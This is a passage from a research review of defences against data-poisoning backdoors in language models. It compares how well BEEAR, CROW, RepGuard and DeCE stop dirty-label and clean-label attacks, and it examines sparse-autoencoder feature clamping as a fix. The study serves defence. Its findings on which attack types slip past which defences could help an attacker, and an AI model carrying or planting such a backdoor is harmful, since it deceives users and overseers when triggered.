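| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Clamping to the base model | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Clamping to a clean fine-tuned model | 3.5% | 5.1% |

BEEAR and CROW stop most dirty-label attacks but almost no clean-label ones, while RepGuard stops most clean-label attacks but almost no dirty-label ones. The pattern was the same in Gemma and Qwen. Zeng and colleagues explain that BEEAR and CROW treat the backdoor as a separate component that the trigger switches on, which suits interaction features. RepGuard and DeCE reshape the model's representations more broadly, which suits a backdoor that shares features with ordinary tasks.

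This explanation is plausible, but so far the only evidence for it is that four defences fit two patterns. A more direct test would track which features each defence changes. The paper's comparison of the four older defences also lists the same undefended ASRs for all three models. These differ from the figures the paper gives for Llama elsewhere, which the first row of the table uses. On harmful requests, CROW left an ASR of 12% to 17% for dirty-label attacks in one study but 76% to 91% in Iwahana and colleagues' study, although both used the same Llama model. Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept default settings, so CROW may need careful tuning, which is difficult for a defender who can't measure the ASR.

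### Feature clamping

If the selected features really cause the backdoor, returning them to normal should stop it. To test this under more realistic conditions, Zeng and colleagues assumed that the defender doesn't know the trigger or the target. The defender records each feature's average activation on a small set of clean texts and on the inputs to be protected, and calculates

score = | average on protected inputs − average on clean texts | / standard deviation on clean texts

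A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The defender then replaces the activations of the highest-scoring features with the same features' activations in a reference model that receives the same input. The interaction feature in the earlier table might drop from 14.1 to about 0.4. The defender doesn't change the other features or the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to capture.

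The reference model can be the original base model or a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. With the base model, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 16% in nearly all combinations but stayed as high as 28% for some clean-label attacks on harmful requests. Llama lost between one and four points of accuracy on the film reviews and news. With a clean fine-tuned model, the ASR never exceeded 15.4%, and accuracy stayed within a point of the clean model's. For dirty-label attacks on Llama with film reviews, the ASR was 3% to 5%, about the same as the clean model's error rate of 4%.

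These results are good evidence that the selected features carry the backdoor. They are weaker evidence of how well clamping would work in practice, and Zeng and colleagues present it mainly as a test of their explanation. A defender who already has a clean model fine-tuned for the task can use it instead of the poisoned one. The reported ASRs are also the lowest that Zeng and colleagues found without much loss of accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not choose the settings that produced them.

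Which features are selected also depends on how many of the protected inputs contain the trigger. If all of them do, the average activation of the interaction feature rises from 0.4 to 14.1. If only one in 100 does, the average rises to about 0.54, which might not stand out among 131,000 features. Suspicious inputs would then have to be identified in some other way before clamping.

### An addition to the model, or part of it?

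The sparse-autoencoder results partly support both sides of the dispute over what a defence should achieve. A dirty-label backdoor looks largely like an addition to the model, so a defender can remove much of it without changing the features the model uses for ordinary texts. This supports the view that a defence need only take away the attacker's control. A clean-label backdoor relies more on features that are already active on ordinary texts. Removing it means changing how the model uses those features, which makes repairing a backdoor harder to distinguish from correcting an ordinary weakness.

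Dirty-label and clean-label attacks differ in degree. About a fifth of the main features in dirty-label attacks were mixed, and about a fifth of those in clean-label attacks were interaction features. Clamping worked against both, so a backdoor that shares features with ordinary tasks may still be repairable. In most of these tests, however, the language model picked a label for a film review or a news item. Zeng and colleagues describe their settings as classification-style and leave open-ended generation to future work.

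"Mixed" does not mean "non-robust". The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues are patterns in the input, whereas a sparse-autoencoder feature is an activation inside one model. Zeng and colleagues classified these activations by when they occur, not by whether they predict the true label or survive an adversary's edits. A mixed feature might represent the word "film", or it might represent genuine praise, which a sentiment classifier ought to use.

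Clamping also uses the clean model as its standard. If that model treats "film" as praise, restoring its activations restores the same mistake. The 2×2 design could help investigate this, because a natural cue should appear in the trigger effect instead of the interaction. Researchers could swap "movie" for "film" in a clean model's input, record which features change, and compare them with the mixed features of a clean-label backdoor. A large overlap would be the first direct evidence that the two weaknesses share internal mechanisms in a language model.
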